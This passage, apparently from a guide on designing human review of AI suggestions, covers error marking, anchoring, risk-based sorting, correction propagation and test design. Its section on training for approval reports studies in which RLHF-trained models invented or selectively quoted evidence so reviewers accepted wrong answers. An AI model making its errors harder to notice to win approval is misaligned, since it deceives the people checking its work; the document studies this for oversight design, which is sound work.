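Software can mark the parts of a suggestion that the model is least sure about. The marks have to fall on the errors, because reviewers may pay less attention to everything else. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors in an unmarked draft, but in a marked draft they catch 90% of the marked errors and 30% of the others. If the marks cover 80% of the errors, reviewers catch 78% overall. If the marks cover only 40%, reviewers catch 54%, fewer than with no marks. With these rates, the marks have to cover more than half of the errors to be useful.

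Before showing marks to anyone, a team can use held-out drafts to measure the share of wrong suggestions that get marked. That share may be low for the errors that reviewers are best able to catch. In Xu and colleagues' study, a confidence threshold missed most of the questions that people got right and the model got wrong.

A link from each claim to its source helps when the source shows whether the claim is true and the reviewer can find the passage quickly. If a drafted note says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, a link to that line of the chart lets the reviewer check the claim without searching for it. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which a sentence from a trusted source answers a factual question.

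Links are less useful for a research report. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that some claims combine several documents and have no citation, and that a cited source may be outdated or disputed. They asked specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on the specialists' own fields, with test claims hidden among the others. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of the test claims were wrong, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of the wrong ones.

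In *DeepFact*, AI agents challenged existing verdicts and supplied evidence, and specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the test claims was 90.9%. Comparing two sets of evidence is probably easier than finding the evidence. But the specialists also had repeated chances to correct themselves, and the agents became stronger each round, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the evidence alone.

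### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

Reviewers who answer before they see the suggestion can't be anchored by it in their first answer. The EduPanel experts worked this way and seldom changed their scores afterwards, even when they disagreed with the software. They revised 21% of their scores where the software showed a planted error and 17% where its score was right. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the wrong score, and these made up less than 4% of all the experts' scores on those items.

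The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but few of those errors affected their final scores. This is encouraging, but no group saw the software's scores before giving its own, so we can't tell how much the order helped.

Reviewers' reluctance to revise also limits what they gain from correct suggestions. On unaltered items, the experts' average error fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the software's scores. A second opinion can still be valuable when a reviewer lacks the knowledge to spot an error. All 12 experts initially accepted one video's claim that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, but EduPanel flagged the mistake.

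Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with related methods, such as making people wait to see an explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. They performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a team that chooses a design by user satisfaction may reject the most effective one.

Answering first also takes time. In the shop example, a curator needs 60 seconds to choose a category and 10 to check one. Asking curators to answer first for every product would therefore take longer than having no suggestions. The method makes more sense for items where a missed error has serious consequences.

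Reviewers also have to act on their doubts. An EduPanel expert who disagreed with the software could leave their own score alone, but in most review software the suggestion takes effect unless the reviewer changes it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right category for the image, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. One remedy is a button that lets a reviewer flag a doubt and holds the item until somebody resolves the doubt.

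### Sorting items by risk

Reviewers can catch more errors in the same time if they spend more of it on the suggestions most likely to be wrong. In Lijo's model, system B's reviewers catch 80% of errors by spending 10 seconds on every item. Suppose a risk score places 80% of the errors in the riskiest fifth of the items. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of those and 5 on each of the others, the total time is the same and they catch 90% of the errors. But if the score is no better than chance, so that the riskiest fifth contains only a fifth of the errors, they catch 64%.

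In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used language models to find doubtful entries in two collections of sentences translated into formal logic. In one collection, 42.5% of the translations were wrong. People could bring that collection to 90% accuracy by reviewing fewer than 20% of its entries with the models' help, compared with more than 76% without it.

Sorting alone can't explain such a large saving. The collection started at 57.5% accuracy, so repairing a fifth of the entries could raise it to 77.5% at most. The software also replaced translations it flagged as wrong, and those automatic repairs must account for part of the improvement. One of the models did raise few false alarms, flagging only about 3% of the correct entries. A team with a less accurate risk score would spend more time on false alarms, and it should still check a random sample of the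 low-risk items for missed errors.

### Training for approval

Training can make errors harder to notice without anyone intending it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts their ratings. If a rater misses an error, the wrong answer gets the same rating as a right one. The model can therefore improve its ratings by making its errors less noticeable.

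*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people caught a model's errors before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Participants had three minutes to check the model's answer to a question about a long story. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, although the model was hardly more accurate. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, the share of wrong programs that participants accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and their programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

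A later re-examination casts doubt on how well these results represent ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the ratings didn't see the story, so training could reward convincing answers but could do little to reward correct ones.

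When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' tests still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that this is much less likely when both the model and its raters have the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

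The same risk applies to a shop that trains its software on curators' decisions, because every wrong category a curator accepts would count as a success. A smaller set of carefully checked decisions would be safer to use.

### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a *prover-verifier game*, which Kim and Lee describe and modify in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). A prover model writes solutions to maths problems, and a less capable verifier model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. During training, a model in a "sneaky" role also tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept every right solution from the prover and reject every possible wrong solution.

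Kirchner and colleagues' checkable model solved 60% of school maths problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. The loss is large, because the checkable model makes twice as many errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the more accurate model's errors, they would have to catch more than 80% of the checkable model's errors for fewer to get through.

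Kim and Lee avoid nearly all of the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The first learns to solve the problems, and the second learns to rewrite each solution in a form that the verifier can check, while keeping the same final answer. When that answer is wrong, the training penalizes especially convincing rewrites, which is roughly the opposite of training a model to win approval. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals.

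Kim and Lee's own version of the one-model game reached only 22.3%, which they note may be partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured as training went on. However, the verifier was a small language model, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. A team could test this by planting the same errors in original and rewritten solutions and comparing how many its reviewers catch in each.

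## Making the repair quick, and letting one correction fix several errors

After noticing a wrong suggestion, a reviewer has to repair it, which takes r seconds in the cost formula. Designers can shorten the repair with better controls. They can also have the software use one correction to fix related errors.

### Controls for changing a suggestion

The quickest way to correct a suggestion depends on where the right answer is. *Interactive Information Extraction with Constrained Conditional Random Fields* (Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues, 2004) describes a program that fills in an address book from the text of an email or web page, and shows the form and the text side by side. If the program picks the wrong name, the user can choose another candidate from a menu next to the field or drag the right words across from the text.

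Kristjansson and colleagues also suggest a "try again" button that replaces a wrong entry with the model's next candidate. This takes one click if the right answer is the model's second guess and five if it is the sixth, so a menu is better when the model's first few guesses are often wrong. The user also needs a way to type an answer that isn't among the candidates.

Good controls can keep people satisfied with an inaccurate system. In the experiment reported in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, 750 people played a game, which the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) describes as operating a simulated crane. Participants could use the automation again or do the work by hand. When they could easily change the results by hand, their satisfaction stayed the same even if the automation was very inaccurate.

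However, participants strongly preferred manual control even when it was much slower and the controls were very poor. Their ratings therefore seem to reflect both how much people like doing a task themselves and how much effort a correction takes. High satisfaction could also hide a decline in the model's accuracy, because users who can easily fix errors have less reason to complain.

### Fixing two fields with one correction

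Suppose an email contains the name "Charles Stanley", and Charles is the surname. The program enters Charles as the first name and Stanley as the last name. In an ordinary form, the user has to correct both fields. In Kristjansson and colleagues' program, the user enters Stanley as the first name, and the program changes the last name to Charles. They call this *correction propagation*, meaning that the system revises its other answers after the user corrects one.

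The program uses a *conditional random field*, a model that labels each word while taking the neighbouring labels into account. In simplified form, it multiplies two kinds of score, one for how well a label suits the word and one for how well it follows the previous label. Here are some invented scores for the two words:

| Word | As a first name | As a last name |
|---|---|---|
| Charles | 4 | 2 |
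| Stanley | 3 | 4 |

A last name after a first name scores 5, a first name after a last name scores 3, and two names of the same kind in a row score 1. The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the best combination by working through the text one word at a time:

1. For "Charles", keep both scores, 4 as a first name and 2 as a last name.
2. For "Stanley" as a last name, compare the two possible labels for "Charles". The products are 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 if Charles is a first name and 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 if it is a last name. Keep the 80.
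3. For "Stanley" as a first name, the products are 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Keep the 18, which has Charles as a last name.
4. Choose the higher of the two remaining products, 80, and trace it back. Charles is the first name and Stanley the last name.

When the user enters Stanley as the first name, the program runs *constrained Viterbi decoding*, which follows the same steps but sets any score that contradicts the correction to zero. This removes the 80 and leaves 18 as the highest product. Tracing it back makes Charles the last name, so the program fixes the swapped names without a special rule.

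The Viterbi algorithm is fast enough to run after every correction. Kristjansson and colleagues' records had 25 kinds of field and about 12 words each. That allows roughly 60 quadrillion ways to label a record, but Viterbi needs fewer than 7,000 comparisons to find the best one. A correction can also affect distant words, because changing one label can change the next, which can change the one after it (Culotta, Kristjansson and colleagues, 2006, *Corrective Feedback and Persistent Learning for Information Extraction*).

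A model that labels each word independently can't propagate corrections in this way. It has only the scores in the table, where Charles gets 4 as a first name and 2 as a last name. Correcting Stanley to a first name changes neither score, so the record would end up with two first names and no last name. A programmer could add a rule that every person has one first name and one last name, but the rule would work only because it links the two fields.

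Using one correction to update other suggestions is useful only where one answer helps predict another. If a curator changes a product's category from lamps to clocks, the software can drop the bulb type it had suggested, but the change is very little help in predicting the product's colour.

### Counting the actions saved

Kristjansson and colleagues measured the benefit by the *expected number of user actions*, the average number of actions, such as clicks, that a user needs to get every field of a record right. With suggestions but no propagation, this is the average number of wrong fields. If the software propagates the first correction, the formula becomes:

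expected actions = share of records with an error + average number of wrong fields left after propagation

The first term counts the first correction, which is needed only for records with an error. The second counts the errors the user still has to fix by hand.

| How the user completes a record | Expected actions |
|---|---|
| Entering every field by hand | 6.31 |
| Correcting suggestions from a model that labels words independently | 0.94 |
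| Correcting suggestions from the conditional random field | 0.73 |
| The same, with propagation after correcting the least confident wrong field | 0.64 |
| The same, with propagation after correcting a random wrong field | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the suggestions themselves, which save 5.58 actions per record. Propagation saves another 0.10, or one action in every ten records.

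Propagation could save only a limited number of actions because it can't replace the first correction in a record, so it can't help when only one field is wrong. The test set had about 656 records, and 276 of them had an error, so first corrections alone account for 0.42 actions per record. That leaves 0.31 actions per record that propagation could have saved, and it saved about a third of them. Longer forms with more related fields might benefit more.

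Correcting a random wrong field worked slightly better than correcting the one with the lowest confidence. Kristjansson and colleagues suggest that a low-confidence field needs only a little more information to change, so it can be better to correct an error with higher confidence and let propagation fix the low-confidence one. The difference was only about seven actions over the whole test set, too few to base a design on. Culotta and colleagues propose directing the user to the field whose correction is likely to fix the most others. Marking the lowest-confidence field is still a good way to help people find errors, since that field was wrong in 226 of the 276 records.

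These tests used simulated users who found every error, always entered the right answer and needed one action for each wrong field. The measure also leaves out the time people need to check what propagation has changed. If one correction takes 10 seconds, propagation saves an average of 1 second per record, and checking its changes could easily take longer.

### Correcting a step or a reason

In some image software, one click redraws a whole stretch of an outline. A correction to part of a model's reasoning can also change its final answer. *Concept bottleneck models* first predict concepts that people have names for, then calculate the answer from them. For example, a model that grades knee arthritis from an X-ray might first predict whether the knee has a bone spur. If it predicts one that the doctor can see isn't there, the doctor can overwrite that prediction and the software recalculates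 the grade.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *IDEA* that some models of this kind treat the concepts as independent. Overwriting one concept can then change the grade but not the other concepts, so the doctor has to correct related mistakes one at a time. The model that labels each word independently has the same limitation.

*Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (Mo, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes software that lets people correct how it interprets a question. If someone asks which languages people speak in the country where a certain author was born, the software shows two steps, finding the country and then finding its languages, with an answer to each. The user can replace, delete or insert a step, and the software rebuilds its database query.

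Showing the steps could help people find and fix errors, but it may save little time on short questions. The questions had about two steps each, and those that needed corrections took an average of 1.4 edits. Asking the question again in different words might be just as quick. Mo and colleagues worked out the necessary edits from the known right answers, and paid workers only reworded them, so the data can't show how often people would find the wrong step themselves.

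IDEA goes further and turns a language model's yes-or-no decisions into a formula that experts can edit. For a loan, the language model lists factors such as stable employment, acceptable debt and a good credit history. It then rates how likely approval is for various combinations of these factors, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". IDEA fits a formula to the ratings:

probability of approval = σ(α + Σ βⱼ·fⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼ·fᵢ·fⱼ)

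Here fⱼ is 1 if factor j is favourable and 0 if it isn't, and βⱼ is its weight. The γᵢⱼ terms adjust for pairs of factors, α is a starting value, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An expert who thinks credit history shouldn't count can set its β and γ terms to zero. In He and colleagues' example, this raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Once the software has the values of the factors, it can recalculate the result almost instantly.

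Written instructions are less reliable than setting the terms to zero, which removes a factor's direct influence completely. When He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

He and colleagues then gave experts 100 decisions that IDEA had got wrong. The experts removed factors they considered irrelevant or added missing ones. These edits corrected 38 of the decisions, while equivalent written feedback to a language model corrected 12. The comparison is fair only if the language model also started out wrong on all 100 decisions.

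38% is a poor result for repairing single decisions, because each decision had only two possible outcomes and anyone who knew the answer was wrong could have fixed it by choosing the other one. Editing the factors takes more effort and is worthwhile only if the edits also improve other decisions. The experiment can't show whether they do, because He and colleagues counted only decisions that were wrong to begin with. The same edits might have made some right decisions wrong.

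### Repeating a correction across a document

Software can also apply a correction to similar places. *ReforMe* (Khanal, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns scanned archive documents into editable text and tables. When a user edits a table or describes a change in words, the system can apply the change to that section only, to all sections with the same type of layout, or to the whole document. It gives a language model the original and corrected versions as an example.

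Twelve people compared ReforMe with an ordinary AI chat program. In one task, ticked boxes in the original documents marked trees that had died, but tables on seven pages lacked this information. Participants had to add the word "dead" to every affected entry. The table shows their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Rating for the seven-page task | Chat program | ReforMe |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of making the same change on many pages | 2.92 | 4.83 |
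| Effort (lower is better) | 4.92 | 3.42 |
| How well they completed the task | 3.92 | 5.08 |

The differences in ease and effort were statistically significant, but the difference in how well participants completed the task was not. Participants gave ReforMe a mixed rating of 4.75 for reducing repetitive work. One said it added "dead" to some entries but missed others, while another said it repeated a change perfectly. Khanal and colleagues relied on ratings and comments, so their results can't show how much time ReforMe saved or how many entries ended up correct.

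When the system applies a correction to similar entries, the ones it misses can be hard to notice. After seeing the correction on the first few pages, a user may assume that the rest are right too. Highlighting the changes doesn't reveal these errors, because they are in entries that didn't change. The system should also list similar entries that it didn't change, so that the user can check them without rereading every page.

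### When propagation changes a right answer

Propagation can also introduce errors. In the ultrasound comparison described earlier, the first correction made the outline worse with two older models. In a form, correcting the company name could cause the software to change a job title that was right.

Kristjansson and colleagues' results give only the net effect of propagation, not how many errors it fixed and how many it caused. In records with at least two wrong fields, the share of wrong words outside the corrected field fell from 20.5% to 15.7%, a 23% reduction in errors. Propagation might have fixed about 5 words in every 100 and spoiled none, or fixed 11 and spoiled 6.

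Propagating a correction can fix other errors, but it can also spoil correct fields that the reviewer may already have checked. Suppose an error takes 10 seconds to repair if the reviewer catches it and 600 if the reviewer misses it, and reviewers catch 90% of wrong fields on a first reading. Each error that propagation fixes then saves an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 600 = 69 seconds. If reviewers notice only 20% of the changes that spoil a field they have already checked, each of these changes takes an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 600 = 482 seconds. To break even, propagation would have to fix about seven errors for each one it causes.

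If the software highlights every change and reviewers notice 90% of the bad ones, a bad change also adds 69 seconds of work. Propagation then saves time overall as long as it fixes more errors than it causes, by enough to offset the time spent checking the highlights. The interface should therefore mark each changed answer and show the old value beside the new one.

The software should also not change any answer the reviewer has entered or explicitly confirmed. Constrained Viterbi decoding can do this by treating confirmed fields as further constraints, which also gives the model more information about the remaining fields. Scrolling past a field shouldn't count as confirming it. If the reviewer rejects the propagated changes, one click should undo them but keep the reviewer's own correction.

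Designers also have to decide whether the software should make changes immediately or ask first. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) tested three levels of automation with 27 people. The middle level, which acted automatically and offered an undo button, had the highest average rating for confidence and comfort (4.02, compared with 3.78 and 3.52 for the others). But in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 13 of 20 people felt less in control of a spreadsheet when an AI assistant carried out tasks automatically, because they could not check its work along the way.

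Immediate changes with an undo button seem to suit a single form, where the reviewer can see every field. For changes across many pages or products, the software should show a preview and let the reviewer choose how far the changes extend. People who work with scanned documents told Khanal and colleagues that they worried about unintended changes, especially to numbers in tables. Participants in the later experiment rated ReforMe's change preview 5.58 out of 7 on average, and its history of earlier versions 6.08. However, a history can restore only what is in the document, so changing a wrong category back doesn't refund customers if the error has already led a shop to charge them the wrong sales tax.

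### Repairing the model around a reported error

Constrained decoding changes the current record but not the model, so if the next email also puts the surname first, the program may repeat the mistake. Culotta and colleagues call updating the model from corrections "persistent learning", and argue that making corrections easier helps with this too, because users will then provide more of them.

*Learning from Our Mistakes* (Raman, Svore and colleagues, 2012) introduced *correctable learning*, which changes only the part of the model around a reported error, whereas ordinary retraining adjusts the whole model. The method uses separate local models for different regions of the data. When someone reports an error, it samples similar data and trains a new local model on that sample. Raman and colleagues report significant improvements over existing methods on several datasets, including ranking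 tasks.

Raman and colleagues also define measures of "correctability", but they call a learning algorithm correctable if it improves when it receives reports of errors. A model could do well on these measures and still make errors that take reviewers a long time to fix. The reports also arrive during training, so using the method with reviewers' daily corrections would go beyond what they tested.

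Changing the model is riskier than changing a record because it affects items that nobody is looking at. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) argues that giving users control over a model may be dangerous if they don't properly understand how it works. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025), healthcare experts valued being able to change a model's training data but feared that wrong changes could be too risky. Those who made the changes by hand trusted and understood the model about as much as those who used automated changes.

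Suppose a curator reports that the software listed the bedside clock as a lamp. A new local model might correctly move other clocks with built-in lights into the clock category, but might also move lamps with a small clock in the base. Before using the new model, the team should run both the old and new versions on similar products whose categories the team has already checked, and count how many each version gets right that the other gets wrong.

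## Testing the design with reviewers

A team has to watch reviewers work to find out whether they notice a new model's errors and manage to correct them. It can count those errors and measure how far each is from the right answer without involving reviewers.

### The near-and-far-error experiment

Manzoor and colleagues' timed experiment with Google's product tree is also the most direct test of whether near errors save reviewers work. They preregistered it, committing to their outcome measures before collecting data. Each of the 104 students had 15 minutes to place up to 82 items and knew that half of the suggested categories were wrong. The wrong ones were one link from the right category for 54 students and five links away for the other 50.

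| | Errors 1 link away | Errors 5 links away |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.7 | 19.1 |
| Time per item | 15.8 s | 20.0 s |
| Items in the right category | 78.9% | 68.6% |
| Time per wrong suggestion | 16.5 s | 24.9 s |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| Wrong suggestions changed to the right category | 75.2% | 53.1% |
| Wrong suggestions changed to another wrong category | 17.2% | 42.6% |

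Students with near errors were faster and more accurate. At these rates, a student would place about 45 items correctly in 15 minutes with near errors and about 31 with far ones.

The students accepted near errors more often than far ones, but they accepted few of either. The larger difference was in how often they found the right category after rejecting an error, which was roughly 81% of the time for near errors (75.2 ÷ 92.4) and only 55% for far ones (53.1 ÷ 95.7).

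The formula used so far assumes that every repair succeeds, so it leaves out these failures. If we count both failed repairs and missed errors, 25% of the near errors and 47% of the far ones ended in a wrong category. Near errors took less time and led to fewer wrong final answers, so they were better here at any value of L, as long as all wrong final answers do equal harm.

Judging by the overall figures, students also changed about one right suggestion in six to a wrong category. They probably distrusted the suggestions because they knew half were wrong. Lijo's AI reviewer likewise checked more as the stated error rate rose. An error rate of 50% is realistic for Pinterest's ranker, which put the right parent first 45% of the time, but not for software that is right 95% of the time. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the same 22-point gap in the share repaired would change overall accuracy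 by about one point.

The students were also new to the tree, and a curator who knows it well might recover from far errors more easily. All the students used the same interface. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether a far error is worse than an empty field.

The experiment also tested a difference of four links, far more than the 0.6 links by which the trained ranker's wrong guesses were closer to the right answer than the transformer's. If the benefit is proportional to distance, 0.6 links would raise reviewers' accuracy on wrong suggestions by about three points and save them a little over a second on each. So although the experiment is good evidence that error distance can matter, it only weakly supports the claim that it mattered much to Pinterest's curators.

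### An experiment in which near errors did the most damage

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third of the participants had no help from AI. The others got a correct AI suggestion for one illegal post and a wrong one for another.

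Some people saw a wrong suggestion that was a near miss, such as the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Others saw a related law that was too broad, or an irrelevant law. Near misses reduced accuracy the most and irrelevant laws the least. The odds of choosing the right law were about ten times as high for people who saw an irrelevant law as for people who saw a near miss.

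The two results may be compatible. In the product tree, a far error could leave a student in the wrong branch with a long search ahead, so near misses were easier to repair. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants saw the same candidate laws whatever the software suggested, so near misses were no easier to repair than irrelevant suggestions, but they were still harder to notice. These participants also weren't lawyers, and someone who can't tell two similar laws apart won't notice that the software has confused them.

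Neither experiment varied how people searched for the answer, so this explanation is untested. Still, it suggests that a team should test in its own interface, with its own reviewers. Reviewers who choose from a short menu may behave like the people in the legal task, while those who search a tree of thousands of categories may behave like the students.

### Building the comparison

An experiment's *arms* are the groups that work under different conditions. To isolate the effect of error distance, the arms should have equally accurate suggestions and differ only in where the wrong ones fall. A shop could set up the test like this:

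1. Collect ordinary products for which the team has carefully established the right category.
2. Choose the products that will have wrong suggestions, mostly from those the model gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. Use the same products in every arm.
3. In the near arm, give each of these products the model's highest-ranked wrong category within two links of the right one. In the far arm, use its highest-ranked wrong category beyond two links. Show the right category for all other products.
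4. In an unassisted arm, show the same products with an empty field.
5. Assign reviewers to the arms at random, and save the results separately from the live catalogue.

Taking the wrong answers from the model's own ranking keeps them plausible. Random assignment matters because reviewers differ in how much they trust software. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures from company reports. Those with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions. If enthusiasts volunteer for the new design, the design may seem to make errors harder to catch than it actually does.

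This test shows whether error distance matters to the team's reviewers. Comparing real suggestions from two candidate models then shows whether the models differ enough for reviewers to benefit. If the models differ in accuracy, the team can use the cost formula, with a term added for failed repairs, to weigh the extra errors against the easier repairs.

Comparing people's accuracy with and without suggestions helps separate the errors that suggestions cause from those that happen because the items are hard. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for defects in video games were right only 20.3% of the time when the AI had misjudged the case. People working by hand were right on only 32.2% of such cases, so the wrong judgments reduced accuracy by about 12 points. Most of the failures would probably have happened without them, so the 20.3%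 figure alone would exaggerate over-reliance. When the AI had also described the scene wrongly, the loss was about 21 points (9.8% against 30.6%).

### Keeping errors as rare as they will be in use

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate at 10%, because more than half of the individual judgments of cancerous images were wrong.

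*The message matters* cites research that found the same effect among expert mammographers in clinical work. Checking suggestions is different from looking for cancer, but a reviewer who finds one error in fifty products may well become less alert in the same way. So a test in which half the suggestions are wrong could overstate how many errors reviewers will catch later.

Practice items can have a similar effect. Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the images people had to label were cancerous. Mixed in with these were other images on which people got feedback after answering. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were. In *Bias in the Loop*, by contrast, it made no clear difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, perhaps because people got no feedback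 on them. A team that trains reviewers with feedback should use the error rate it expects in practice.

The AI's error rate can determine which design performs better. Sekwenz and colleagues compared an ordinary suggestion of one law with a display of arguments for and against several. When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people chose the right law with the single suggestion and 74.0% with the arguments. When the AI was right, 86.7% chose the right law with the single suggestion and 82.0% with the arguments.

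With half the suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, people gave far more right answers when they saw the arguments. But if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time, the single suggestion would produce more right answers overall. This calculation assumes the 4.7-point difference is real, although it was small enough to be due to chance. People were also faster with the single suggestion when it was right, taking a median of 204 seconds against 236 with the arguments. Recalculating the averages this way is a useful check on any experiment with an artificial error rate, but it can't correct for people becoming less careful when errors are rare.

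### Scoring detection and repair separately

A single accuracy figure would have hidden the most interesting result in the students' experiment, which is that far errors were slightly easier to notice and much harder to repair. Three rates keep these apart:

detection rate = wrong suggestions changed or flagged ÷ wrong suggestions shown

repair rate = wrong suggestions changed to the right answer ÷ wrong suggestions changed or flagged

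false alarm rate = right suggestions changed or flagged ÷ right suggestions shown

Multiplying the detection rate by the repair rate gives the share of wrong suggestions that end up right. For the students' near errors, that share is 0.924 × 0.814 = 0.752. Testers also need the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every suggestion has a perfect detection rate. Reviewers need a way to flag a doubt without changing the answer, since the experts that Dong and colleagues studied often disagreed with a planted error but did not change their own score.

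The test should have reviewers correct the errors they find, even if the team mainly wants to measure how many they find. In *Bias in the Loop*, some people only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. A test in which reviewers only mark suggestions as right or wrong may therefore overstate how many errors they will reject when rejecting one creates more work.

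An average detection rate can also hide which kinds of error reviewers miss. People in the same experiment caught 82% of figures with mistyped or invented digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required applying the reporting rules. If a team plants mostly typing errors, the high detection rate won't apply to a model that usually errs by misreading the rules. The planted errors should resemble the model's own in kind and proportion.

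Reviewers should work at their normal speed while the team times every item. The team should also record how far each wrong final answer is from the right one, because a slightly wrong answer may do less harm than one that is far off. Sekwenz and colleagues recorded this distance on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Errors that look right, and items nobody suggested

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* that suggestions can affect people's work on items without suggestions. They asked 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school, to mark the medical terms in hospital notes and link each to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second part of the study, some clinicians received notes in which software had already marked and labelled the easier terms.

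Clinicians with these suggestions found a median of 58% of the terms that the software had not marked, while those without suggestions found 74%. This is a form of anchoring, in which the marked terms seem to draw attention away from the rest of the note.

Only three people worked without suggestions in that part, so the comparison between groups is weak on its own. The clinicians' earlier results make it more convincing, because all of them had first worked on notes with no terms marked in advance. Compared with those results, success at finding comparable unmarked terms fell by an average of 12% among clinicians who were then given suggestions and rose by 4% among the three who still had none. Everyone with suggestions believed the suggestions had made the other terms easier to find, so asking reviewers would not have revealed the problem.

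Clinicians with suggestions still found slightly more terms in total, because the software had marked so many for them. Showing suggestions may therefore suit a hospital that needs a fairly complete list, but it is worse for a team collecting examples of what its software misses.

The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels, and individuals ranged from 8% to 58%. Ten people accepted "persistence", a concept that means mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. A mental trait would probably be far from a cough in a tree of medical concepts, but the name looks right at a glance. Error distance is therefore an imperfect guide to how noticeable an error is, so a test should include far errors with plausible names.

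Detection also depends on where reviewers expect errors. In the first part of the study, clinicians marked each term themselves and the software listed ten possible labels. For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the right label from the list for a quarter of the less obvious terms. This group searched beyond the list 82% of the time when the software itself had failed to list the right label, but only 73% of the time when the researchers had removed it. They correctly marked and labelled 53% of the terms whose label the researchers had removed, compared with 76% in the other groups.

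The clinicians had apparently learned which terms the software often got wrong. Planting errors on items that the model normally gets right can therefore make reviewers seem less vigilant than they are with the model's real errors. A small, separate set of these planted errors is still worth including, because a model may start to get easy items wrong after an update.

### How many wrong suggestions a test needs

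Suppose a team wants to find out whether reviewers catch 90% of errors with one design and 80% with another, as in the comparison of systems A and B. A standard formula gives the number of wrong suggestions needed in each arm:

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For catch rates of 90% and 80%, n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 197 wrong suggestions in each arm. Smaller differences require many more. Distinguishing 90% from 85% would require 683 per arm, and detecting the trained ranker's possible gain, from 72% to 75% of wrong suggestions repaired, would require about 3,400.

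These numbers assume that every response is independent. In practice, a careless reviewer misses many errors and a careful one misses few, so 20 responses from one person contain less information than one response from each of 20 people. The team has to multiply n by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of wrong suggestions each reviewer sees, and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's responses are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than different people's) to 1 (identical). *Bias in the Loop* planned for a design effect of 1.25. Among Levy and colleagues' clinicians, the share of wrong labels that each person accepted had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.1. With that value, the test of 90% against 80% needs:

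| Wrong suggestions per reviewer | Design effect | Wrong suggestions per arm | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
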